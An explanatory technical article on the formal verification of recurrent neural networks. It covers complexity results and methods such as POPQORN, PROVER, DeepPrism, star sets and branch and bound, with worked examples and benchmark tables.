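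Computer scientists classify such questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their length. The length here is the number of digits needed to write down the weights, the two sets of states and $T$. Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of this length.

A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, a large sudoku is hard to solve, but a finished grid is quick to check. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP, but all known methods take exponential time on some cases. NEXP is defined the same way, except that the check can take exponential time. No polynomial-time method can exist for its hardest questions, which are called NEXP-complete.

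A question is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable.

For a problem in NP, the two answers can differ in how easy they are to check. We can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it. A certificate that no counterexample exists has to rule out every allowed start, and all known kinds of certificate are exponentially long in the worst case.

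### Feedforward networks are already hard

If we knew for every ReLU whether its input was negative or positive, the network would be a linear function, and linear programming could answer the question in polynomial time. But each ReLU has two cases, so $n$ ReLUs have $2^n$ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid exponential growth altogether.

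The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are each 0 or 1 and conditions such as "at least one of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1", and it asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. A small piece of network can check this condition:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

The result is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds the results for all the conditions, and the verifier has to determine whether the total can reach the number of conditions.

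However, a network's inputs can also be fractions. Three inputs of 1/3 give a result of 1, although none of them is 1. The specification therefore has to rule out fractions, for example by requiring that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1) = \varepsilon$$

for each input $x$ between 0 and 1, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The left side equals $\varepsilon$ only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. The original proof had gaps in its handling of fractions and elsewhere, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. They also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

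Unrolling makes the number of ReLUs grow with the horizon. A recurrent network with 64 ReLU units, run on a day's 288 glucose readings, unrolls into a feedforward network with 18,432 ReLUs. Trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would take $2^{18{,}432}$ linear programs, a number with more than 5,500 digits.

### A tape in a single number

We need a recurrent network that can run any program to show that unlimited time makes the problem undecidable. The usual model of a program is a Turing machine. It has a finite list of rules, a tape of bits, and a head that reads one bit, may change it, and moves one place left or right. With enough tape, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. In 1991 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network can imitate a Turing machine by storing a tape of any length in a single number.

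Using the bits directly as binary digits doesn't work. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different tapes would look identical. The first digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore used base 4, with the digit 1 for a bit of 0 and the digit 3 for a bit of 1. A tape with bits $u_1, \dots, u_n$ becomes

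$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2u_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

If the first bit is 0, $x$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. If it is 1, $x$ lies between 3/4 and 1. No tape has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, so a continuous function can rise from 1 to 3 in that gap and still read every tape correctly:

$$\mathrm{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac12\big) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac34\big).$$

The network removes the first digit by computing $4x - \mathrm{lead}(x)$ and puts a digit $d$ at the front by computing $(x + d)/4$. The table shows how the network uses these operations to change the first bit of the tape 101 from 1 to 0.

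| Operation | Calculation | Tape afterwards | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the tape | 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 | 101 | 55/64 |
| Read the first digit | 1 + 8 × 23/64 − 8 × 7/64 = 3 | 101 | 55/64 |
| Remove it | 4 × 55/64 − 3 | 01 | 7/16 |
| Put a 0 at the front | (7/16 + 1)/4 | 001 | 23/64 |

A full simulation uses two such numbers, one for the tape to the left of the head and one for the rest. To move the head, the network removes a digit from one number and adds it to the other. A few extra digits record where the machine is in its program. If the forbidden states are those in which the program has stopped, a verifier that could always decide whether the network reaches one would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

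### Four numbers are enough

How large does such a network have to be? Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied networks that repeatedly apply the same function,

$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k).$$

The state $x_k$ consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. $N$ is a ReLU network with a width of 4, meaning that no layer has more than four neurons, though it may have many layers. Bournez and colleagues proved that the difficulty of reachability depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

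| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| $T$, written in unary | NP-complete |
| $T$, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

Unary notation writes a number as a row of marks, so a million takes a million marks, compared with 20 digits in binary. If $T$ is written in unary, a program can run the network for $T$ steps in time polynomial in the length of the question. In binary, each extra digit doubles the number of steps, so even checking one counterexample can take exponential time. Keeping the network narrow therefore does not make verification easy, except at width 1. Whether it is easy at width 2 is an open question.

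The theorem covers the questions verifiers ask in practice, which usually describe the allowed starts as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The glucose specification, for example, lets every reading vary by 5 units. Earlier simulations of this kind were correct only for starts that encoded a tape exactly, and there are gaps between any two such points. Almost every point in a box encodes nothing. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and neither 0 nor 2 is a permitted digit. From such a start, the network might enter the forbidden region even if the program never stops. The answer to the reachability question would then not depend on whether the program halts, so a proof for boxes based on those simulations would fail.

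The network can't avoid this by first moving every point to a valid encoding. A continuous function maps a box to a connected set, but there is a gap between any two valid encodings, so the function would send the whole box to a single point.

Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth number as a warning flag. It starts at 0, and before each step of the simulation the network tests the first digit of each tape number $x$ with

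$$e(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 4x) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 - |4x - \tfrac52|\big).$$

This error is zero only when the first digit is 1 or 3. (A network can compute the absolute value with two more ReLUs.) The error is 0 for 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, and 1/2 for 1/8. The flag keeps the largest error so far, so it never falls, and the forbidden region includes only states whose flag is 0. A start of 1/8 therefore raises the flag to 1/2 at once and can never count as a counterexample. One digit per test is enough because the simulation brings each new digit to the front before reading it, and digits that the head never reaches don't affect the program.

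The simulation has to be exact, because removing a digit multiplies $x$ by 4, along with any error in it. An error of $10^{-12}$ can grow to about 1 after 20 removals. But accepting a less precise answer doesn't make the problem easier. Bournez and colleagues showed that approximating the smallest possible output to within any margin below 1/4, on a scale from 0 to 1, is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable under the same three limits.

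### Networks that keep receiving inputs

The width-4 network receives no input after the start, so it is more like a forecaster that runs on its own predictions than a glucose monitor that gets a new reading at every step. For the monitor, the verifier has to consider every possible sequence of readings as well as every possible starting point.

Bollig covers this case for ReLU networks that read words, meaning sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet. He proves that it is undecidable whether some word brings the output to a given threshold. The proof starts from a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Given a set of pairs of strings, the task is to decide whether we can choose a series of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together. For example, with the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), choosing the first,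 third, second and third pairs gives 101110011 both ways. No program can solve every puzzle of this type.

A recurrent network can check a proposed solution. Each symbol of its input names one pair, and the hidden state stores the two joined strings as numbers $p$ and $q$. Appending a bit $u$ to a string changes its number from $p$ to $(p + u)/2$. The network then computes

$$r = \frac{p + (1 - q)}{2},$$

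which equals 1/2 only if $p = q$. After a recoding that gives different strings different numbers, $r$ can reach exactly 1/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. In Bollig's proof, $p$ and $q$ are probabilities in a machine that moves at random between a few states, and the ReLU network tracks these probabilities exactly.

Bollig concludes that most non-trivial verification tasks for recurrent networks are undecidable too, and that researchers need to find suitable restrictions. One restriction that works is to replace the ReLU in the hidden layer with a function that outputs only 0 or 1. A hidden state of $n$ numbers then has at most $2^n$ values, so a program can search them all.

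### What finite precision changes

Real chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, so every deployed network has finitely many hidden states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision can recognise exactly the same sets of sequences as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed list of states. Reachability is then decidable, because a program can follow every transition until it finds no new states.

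But at 32 bits per number, the 64-unit LSTM from earlier sections has up to $2^{4096}$ states, or about $10^{1233}$, so decidability alone is of little practical use.

Finite precision also breaks the tape encoding. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 zeros this way. The undecidability theorems therefore do not apply directly to networks on ordinary hardware.

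*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) shows that it is NP-hard even to approximate the largest difference between the outputs of a recurrent network and those of a probabilistic finite-state machine on a finite set of sequences. This holds for finite-precision networks too, and the argument extends to LSTMs and GRUs. The proof uses a network that does not use its memory, so the difficulty does not come from recurrence.

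Counting needs far fewer bits than storing a tape, and twenty bits are enough to count to a million. An LSTM can count by holding its forget and input gates at 1 and setting its candidate to 1 or −1, which raises or lowers the cell state by 1. Weiss and colleagues show that LSTMs and ReLU networks can count in this way, while GRUs and tanh networks cannot, because their states stay between −1 and 1.

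They also trained 10-unit networks to accept strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, using up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM continued to work up to 256 of each, then began to reject balanced strings and accept strings with one b too many. Its gates had not opened fully, so each a might add 0.99 while each b subtracted only 0.98, and the differences built up. The GRU made such mistakes with as few as 39 a's, well within its training range. For the LSTM, a correct certificate covering 500 steps would not have ruled out failures at 600 steps.

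### State-space models are no easier

State-space models, such as Mamba, update their state linearly, which raises the question of whether they are easier to verify. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, asked whether a given model accepts at least one input sequence. They considered time-invariant models, which multiply the state by the same matrix at every step, and diagonal gated models, in which the factors multiplying the state can depend on the input, as they do in Mamba.

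| Restriction | Time-invariant | Diagonal gated |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Limited input length, limit written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Limited input length, limit written in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

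PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though the program may take exponential time. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class.

The undecidability proof uses a machine with two counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines can run any program, so their halting problem is undecidable. The state-space model reads the steps of a supposed run as input and checks them, so it does not have to run the machine itself. The first layer adds up the changes to the counters. The second recovers the previous symbol with the update $h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t$, which works like the base-4 tape, and checks that each step follows the rules. The third adds up the violations. The model accepts only if there are no violations and the machine has stopped, so it accepts some sequence exactly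 when the machine halts.

All three state updates are linear, and the nonlinear functions between them perform the checks. The counters need only a logarithmic number of bits, so slowly growing precision is enough for undecidability. The same approach should work for an LSTM with growing precision, since LSTMs can also count.

A model with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per layer and a constant $b$ bits per number has at most $2^{Ldb}$ states, so a long enough input must bring it back to an earlier state. If an accepted sequence visits the same state twice, we can cut out the part between the two visits and the model will still accept the rest. A verifier therefore has to consider only sequences up to a certain length, but that length can be enormous. Even a small model with four layers, 16 numbers per layer and 8 bits per number has up to $2^{512}$ states, or about $10^{154}$. Coarser rounding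 does not remove the difficulty, since Alsmann and Lange proved PSPACE-hardness for diagonal gated models with only six bits per number.

### Smooth functions and trained networks

LSTMs use the sigmoid and tanh instead of ReLU, which raises a further problem for exact proofs. Bollig describes a general language for specifying properties of networks that use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Whether an algorithm can decide every statement in this language is equivalent to an open question that the logician Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with the exponential function.

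Verification becomes easier if the verifier is allowed a tolerance $\delta$. It must answer "yes" if some allowed start leads to within $\delta$ of the forbidden region and "no" if every start stays more than $2\delta$ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues proved that even this easier problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with the common smooth activation functions, both for a single pass and for $T$ steps with $T$ written in unary. It is not known whether the $T$-step problem becomes NEXP-complete when $T$ is written in binary.

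The networks in these proofs are built by hand, and Weiss and colleagues think gradient descent is unlikely to find such finely tuned constructions. The tape simulation needs small differences to grow by a factor of 4 whenever it removes a digit, but in a contracting network, differences shrink. Bournez and colleagues expect that networks that never enlarge differences avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, at least when the number of steps is limited, but they have not proved it. A trained LSTM, however, may enlarge differences.

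Trained feedforward networks have turned out to be easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for example that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs and therefore about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search and seldom had to split the problem into separate cases.

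Sälzer and Lange give a theoretical reason why this can work. Verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. In practice, the ReLUs that matter are those whose input can be either positive or negative for the allowed starts. If only 20 of the 300 can switch, about a million linear programs are enough. A smaller box usually leaves fewer ReLUs that can switch. In a recurrent network, however, the range of possible hidden states often widens from step to step, so a ReLU that cannot switch at step 1 may be able to at step 50.

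## How do verifiers prove a property over a fixed number of steps?

To prove a property over a fixed number of steps, a verifier can unroll a recurrent network and treat it as a feedforward one. Exact methods pass the unrolled network to a general-purpose solver, which either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. These methods soon become too slow as the number of steps grows, so most recent verifiers compute an over-approximation of the reachable set instead. If this larger set meets the specification, the property is proved. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may lie in a part of the set that the network never reaches.

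### Handing the unrolled network to a solver

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, translated unrolled ReLU networks into mixed-integer linear programs. These are lists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Suppose the input $a$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and let $h$ be its output. A switch variable $\delta$ and four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

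$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le a - l\,(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $\delta = 1$ the constraints force $h = a$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $h = 0$. The verifier adds the limits on the inputs and the negation of the specification. Any values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that there are none, it has proved the property.

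The test network had 16 hidden units and balanced a simulated pendulum by pushing it left or right at every step. Each push affects the next input, so the program also had to include the pendulum's motion, which Akintunde and colleagues approximated with a second ReLU network. The pendulum started at most 2.8 degrees to the right of vertical, and the specification limited how far left it could be after a given number of steps. With three steps and a limit of about 2.6 degrees, the solver found a counterexample in which the pendulum started upright and motionless, and the network pushed it in the same direction every time until it passed the limit.

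The longest horizon was eight steps, and the running time depended heavily on how the unrolled network handled its inputs. One version multiplied all the inputs by $W_x$ at the start and carried the results forward. The other carried the original inputs forward and multiplied each one at its own step. Both compute the same function, but an input here has two numbers and a hidden state has 16, so carrying the original inputs takes fewer variables. At eight steps, the second version used 4,970 variables and its slowest query took 32 seconds, compared with 11,130 variables and 693 seconds for the first.

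These inequalities work only for functions made of straight pieces. In *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*, Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle (2023) used iSAT, a solver that accepts the sigmoid and tanh directly, to check safety properties of an LSTM. Such a solver uses the equations to narrow the range of each variable, and splits a range in two when it can narrow no further. It can prove that no violation exists, but sometimes it can only confine a possible violation to a very small range for each variable. In a later thesis, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, Moradkhani (2024) attributes existing solvers' difficulty with neural networks to the networks' size and nonlinearity.

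### Enclosing the network between two linear functions

A faster approach bounds the output above and below by linear functions of the inputs, whose largest and smallest values are easy to calculate. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first to do this for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. We can write out the method's four parts for a plain network that runs for two steps from $h_0 = 0$ and has a single output $y = w\,h_2 + c$, where $w$ is a row of weights.

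First, the verifier finds a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every pre-activation, meaning every entry of $a_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b$. Next, it encloses the activation function between two straight lines over that range. A ReLU whose range lies entirely on one side of zero is already a straight line. If the range crosses zero, POPQORN uses

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(a - l).$$

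For tanh and the sigmoid, it uses other pairs of lines that enclose the curve over the range.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound on $y$, it replaces each entry of $h_2$ with its upper line if the entry's weight in $w$ is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. Let $\Lambda_2$ be the row $w$ with each entry multiplied by the slope of the chosen line, and let $k_2$ collect the constants. Then

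$$y \;\le\; \Lambda_2 a_2 + k_2 \;=\; \Lambda_2 W_h\, h_1 + \Lambda_2 W_x\, x_2 + \Lambda_2 b + k_2.$$

The bound now depends on $h_1$, with $\Lambda_2 W_h$ as its row of weights. Choosing lines for $h_1$ by the signs of these weights gives a row $\Lambda_1$ and a constant $k_1$, and only the inputs remain:

$$y \;\le\; \Lambda_1 W_x\, x_1 + \Lambda_2 W_x\, x_2 + K, \qquad K = (\Lambda_1 + \Lambda_2)\,b + k_1 + k_2.$$

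Finally, the verifier maximises the right side over the allowed inputs. If each entry of $x_t$ can differ from its recorded value $x_t^0$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst case moves every entry in the direction that raises the bound:

$$y \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{2} \Big( \Lambda_t W_x\, x_t^0 + \varepsilon\, \|\Lambda_t W_x\|_1 \Big) + K,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound. For a classifier, it is enough to show that the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. For the glucose forecaster in the first section, both bounds must be within 10 units of the original prediction.

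The same procedure gives the limits on the pre-activations, first with $a_1$ as the output, then $a_2$, and so on. Each later step needs a longer backward pass, so 20 steps take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 substitutions instead of 20. The limits also depend on $\varepsilon$, and there is no formula for the largest $\varepsilon$ that the method can certify. Ko and colleagues find it by repeatedly testing a value and moving it up or down.

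### A two-step example

Take a network with two hidden units, $p$ and $q$, which both start at zero:

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1} - q_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - 1).$$

Both recorded inputs are 1, and each can be off by 0.5. The specification requires the output $p_2$ to be at most 2.6. The network caps the first input at 1 and adds the second, so the true maximum is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the specification holds.

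The simplest verifier tracks only the range of each unit. After the first step, $p_1$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and $q_1$ is between 0 and 0.5. The verifier doesn't track how the two are related, so it calculates that $p_1 - q_1$ could be as large as 1.5 and the output as large as 3. That case is impossible, because $p_1$ reaches 1.5 only when $x_1$ is 1.5, and then $q_1$ is 0.5.

Linear bounds keep part of it. The unit $p_1$ always equals $x_1$ here. The pre-activation of $q_1$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so its lower line is $0.5(x_1 - 1)$. Since $q_1$ has a negative weight in the output, the verifier uses this lower line:

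$$p_2 \;\le\; x_1 - 0.5\,(x_1 - 1) + x_2 \;=\; 0.5\,x_1 + x_2 + 0.5 \;\le\; 2.75.$$

Half of $x_1$ cancels, which improves the bound from 3 to 2.75. That is still above 2.6, so the verifier cannot prove the specification, even though it is true.

### Why the error accumulates

Over-approximation errors can grow even when the network itself magnifies nothing. Suppose that a hidden state of two numbers rotates by 45 degrees at each step, with no input and no activation function:

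$$h_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1}.$$

If the possible starting states form a square, the reachable set at every later step is a square of the same size. A verifier that keeps only a range for each number must enclose that square in a box with horizontal and vertical sides. After the first step, the true square stands on one corner, and the box around it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no state can reach, so the verifier needs a new box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. After 20 steps, the box is $(\sqrt{2})^{20} = 1{,}024$ times as wide.

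Backward substitution avoids the problem in this example because it multiplies the rotations together before calculating any range. But it cannot remove the gap between the two lines that bound each activation function. For a ReLU whose input ranges from $-r$ to $r$, the lines are $r/2$ apart. A gap at the first step passes through the weights of every later step and also widens the input ranges there, which moves the later lines further apart.

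### Planes for the gates of an LSTM

Each of an LSTM's three gates multiplies one uncertain quantity by another. An expression such as $s(v)\tanh(z)$ depends on two numbers, so its graph is a surface. The verifier must bound this surface with one plane above it and one below. The surface is nearly flat where the gate is closed and follows the tanh curve where the gate is open. A plane has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot fit both parts closely.

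For example, suppose that a gate $g$ is between 0.12 and 0.88 and that the stored value $c$ is between −1 and 1. The product $gc$ differs from $0.5c$ by $(g - 0.5)\,c$, which is at most 0.38 in size, so

$$0.5\,c - 0.38 \;\le\; g\,c \;\le\; 0.5\,c + 0.38.$$

After a single multiplication, these planes are 0.76 apart, more than a third of the stored value's range. A 64-unit LSTM performs 192 such multiplications per step, or about 55,000 over a day's 288 glucose readings.

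Ko and colleagues search for each plane by gradient descent, which is slow. On 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with 14 steps.

In *Cert-RNN* (2021), Du, Ji and colleagues replaced the search with formulas. They require the upper and lower planes to be parallel and work out the best pair for each of nine cases of the sigmoid-tanh product, determined by the ranges of the two inputs. Their verifier represents each set of states as a zonotope, which is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Units that depend on the same input share multipliers, so the verifier tracks how they vary together.

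Du and colleagues tested 32-unit LSTMs on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a disturbance in only one slice of the image at a time. For images read in a single step, their method certified an average disturbance of 0.0187, compared with POPQORN's 0.0152, and took under 3 minutes instead of 47. For images read in seven steps, it took 1.5 hours instead of about 25, but the certified disturbance was almost the same, at 0.0056 compared with 0.0054. Both values are equivalent to between one and two grey levels on an ordinary image's scale of 0 to 255.

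PROVER, which Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, finds each plane in two stages. It first samples 100 points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the plane that lies below all of them with the smallest total distance. The surface may still dip below this plane between the sampled points, which would make the verifier unsound. PROVER therefore calculates the deepest dip exactly, by checking the points where the derivatives are zero and the edges and corners, and lowers the plane by that amount.

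The closest plane for one product does not always give the best bound for the whole network, so a more precise version of PROVER computes five candidate planes for each side, one from samples of the whole rectangle of inputs and four from triangular parts of it. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the final bound without losing soundness. For a disturbance in the first slice of a seven-step digit image, PROVER took 65 seconds per example with single planes and 348 seconds with weighted planes. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds and certified smaller disturbances than either version.

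In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that PROVER chooses the upper and lower planes independently. Their verifier, DeepPrism, chooses both together so that the solid between them has a small volume and surface area. The table shows the share of digit images certified with one plane on each side, when every pixel can change by 0.012.

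| Steps | Hidden units | Layers | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14% | 53% |

In these tests, certification became harder with more steps and more layers, but not with more units per layer. With several planes per product, the two verifiers performed about equally well. Dividing the input rectangle more finely helped more. At a disturbance of 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of images with four triangles, taking 22 seconds, and 64% with 16 small rectangles, taking 38 seconds.

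### Certifying a speech recogniser

Ryou and colleagues also used PROVER on LSTMs that recognise single spoken words, producing the first such certificates for speech. A program first converts the sound into the strengths of different frequencies, which involves squares and logarithms, and then passes the result to the LSTM. PROVER encloses these functions between lines as well. When Ryou and colleagues used plain ranges for this part instead, the certified share of spoken digits fell from 70% to 20% at a disturbance of −80 decibels.

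The decibel values compare the largest allowed change in the sound wave with the wave's peak. The first network in the table has two LSTM layers of 32 units and processes about 15 steps per recording. The second has two layers of 50 units and distinguishes 35 words. The shares include only recordings that the network classified correctly before the change.

| Task | Accuracy | Disturbance | Change relative to the peak | Certified share |
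|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, single planes | 83.6% | −90 dB | 1 in 32,000 | 86% |
| Digits, single planes | 83.6% | −80 dB | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Commands, weighted planes | 80% | −110 dB | 1 in 316,000 | 75% |
| Commands, weighted planes | 80% | −100 dB | 1 in 100,000 | 46% |

These disturbances are far smaller than those caused by a passing car or a cheap microphone. In a common 16-bit sound file, the smallest possible change in a sample is 1/32,768 of the maximum volume, or about −90 decibels. The results for commands cover only changes smaller than that.

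### Star sets

A star set is a more flexible shape than a box or a zonotope. It contains all points

$$c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m$$

whose coefficients $\alpha_i$ satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Multiplying a star by a matrix changes only the centre $c$ and the vectors $v_i$, so a rotation causes no error. Each new input adds its own coefficients, while the old ones continue to record how the hidden state depends on earlier inputs.

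Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, used stars to compute the exact reachable set of ReLU networks. When a unit's input can have either sign, the verifier cuts the star in two. It leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the unit to zero in the negative part. A network with $n$ hidden units can produce up to $2^{nT}$ stars after $T$ steps.

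The actual number of stars varied widely between inputs. Tran and colleagues tested a small speaker-recognition network on 25 artificial inputs. Each input repeated the same 40 numbers at every step, and each number could change by up to 0.01. For one input, a single star was enough for all 20 steps, and the proof took 0.01 seconds. For another, the number of stars grew from 3 after five steps to 4,181 after 20, and the calculation took more than six minutes. At 20 steps, the method was on average about ten times as fast as the solver-based tool of Akintunde and colleagues.

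At 20 steps, the exact method found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs. RnnVerify, an earlier tool that uses invariants, had reported this network robust on all 25. Tran and colleagues found that RnnVerify still reported this when they raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1. A program that implements a sound method can still give unsound results, and independent verifiers are one way to find such errors.

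An approximate version avoids the growing number of stars by keeping a single star and enclosing each ReLU that can switch in a triangle. It can calculate each unit's range precisely with linear programming, or estimate it quickly. For a network with eight memory units and a horizon of 20 steps, the method proved 17 of 25 cases with precise ranges, at about 11 seconds per case, and 9 with quick estimates, at 0.07 seconds per case.

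### Splitting a range in two

Splitting can also tighten linear bounds. In the two-step example, the loose bound came from $q_1$, whose pre-activation $x_1 - 1$ can have either sign. If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $q_1$ is exactly $x_1 - 1$ and the output is $1 + x_2$, which is at most 2.5. If $x_1$ is at most 1, then $q_1$ is zero and the output is $x_1 + x_2$, again at most 2.5. Both cases satisfy the limit of 2.6, so one split turns an inconclusive result into a certificate. The verifier must keep the condition that $x_1$ is at most 1 in the second case, because without it the bound would rise to 3.

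Repeating this process is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits a range if the bounds are too loose, and continues with each part. Each level of splits can double the number of cases, so the verifier must choose carefully which unit to split. For curved functions, it must also choose where to split, because zero is not the obvious point for a sigmoid or a product of gates. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) present in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. It chooses a unit by estimating the benefit of each split from the existing linear bounds. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international competition for neural network verification in 2023 and 2024.

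In a recurrent network, the timing of a split also matters, because a tighter range at an early step tightens the ranges at all later steps. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses this to refine POPQORN's bounds. If these don't prove the property, the verifier ranks all units whose range crosses zero using SHAP, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the correct label's score. It then splits the five highest-ranked units in order of time, recalculating the bounds for all later steps after each split.

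Lin and Hong illustrate the method with invented numbers for a two-step network. The correct label scores at least 0.18, but another label could score up to 0.21, so the first attempt fails. Two units have ranges that cross zero, one at the first step (−0.04 to 0.09) and one at the second (−0.02 to 0.05). The verifier splits the earlier unit into a positive and a negative case. In the positive case, the correct label scores at least 0.23 and the others at most 0.19. In the negative case, it scores at least 0.27 and the others at most 0.17. The correct label scores highest in both cases, so the verifier can certify the result without splitting the other unit.

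In the experiments, Lin and Hong took 50 samples for each network and increased the allowed disturbance in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed. They then checked whether splitting could certify the sample at that same disturbance. These are some of the results:

| Network | Data | Steps | Samples where plain bounds failed | Certified after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 64 units | photographs | 8 | 50 | 32 |
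| ReLU, 64 units | photographs | 32 | 50 | 12 |
| ReLU, 64 units | pen strokes | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| ReLU, 64 units | pen strokes | 45 | 50 | 3 |
| LSTM, 32 units | digit images | 2 | 34 | 23 |
| LSTM, 32 units | digit images | 7 | 50 | 8 |

Splitting helps less as sequences get longer, because a few splits remove a smaller part of the accumulated error. With 128 tanh units, splitting did not help with any pen-stroke sample at 35 or 40 steps. A success in this test can mean a certified disturbance only 0.001 larger than before.

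Splitting always took longer than computing the plain bounds alone, and the extra time grew with the length of the sequence. Most of that extra time went into recalculating the bounds for each case, and little into ranking the units. Tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks, because a split makes the bounds on a ReLU exact but only brings the lines around a tanh closer together. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong choose the splitting point that leaves the smallest area between the lines, which takes even longer.

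### How far the certificates reach

The largest network certified in these studies is PROVER's classifier of human movements, which has four LSTM layers of 256 units each, or more than 1.8 million parameters. It recognises six activities from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data. The longest sequences were certified on much smaller networks. Du and colleagues certified a 32-unit LSTM that detects malicious web addresses averaging 48 characters, but only against a change to one character at a time, and the run took almost a week. The helicopter weight estimator's 25 steps are within the range of lengths certified in these studies, but a day of 288 glucose readings is far longer.

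These certificates cover only small regions of inputs, and almost all future inputs will lie outside them. A certificate also does not show that the network's decision is correct. The command recogniser was right on 80% of recordings, and PROVER certified 46% of those correct decisions at −100 decibels, so only about 37% of all recordings were both correct and certified.

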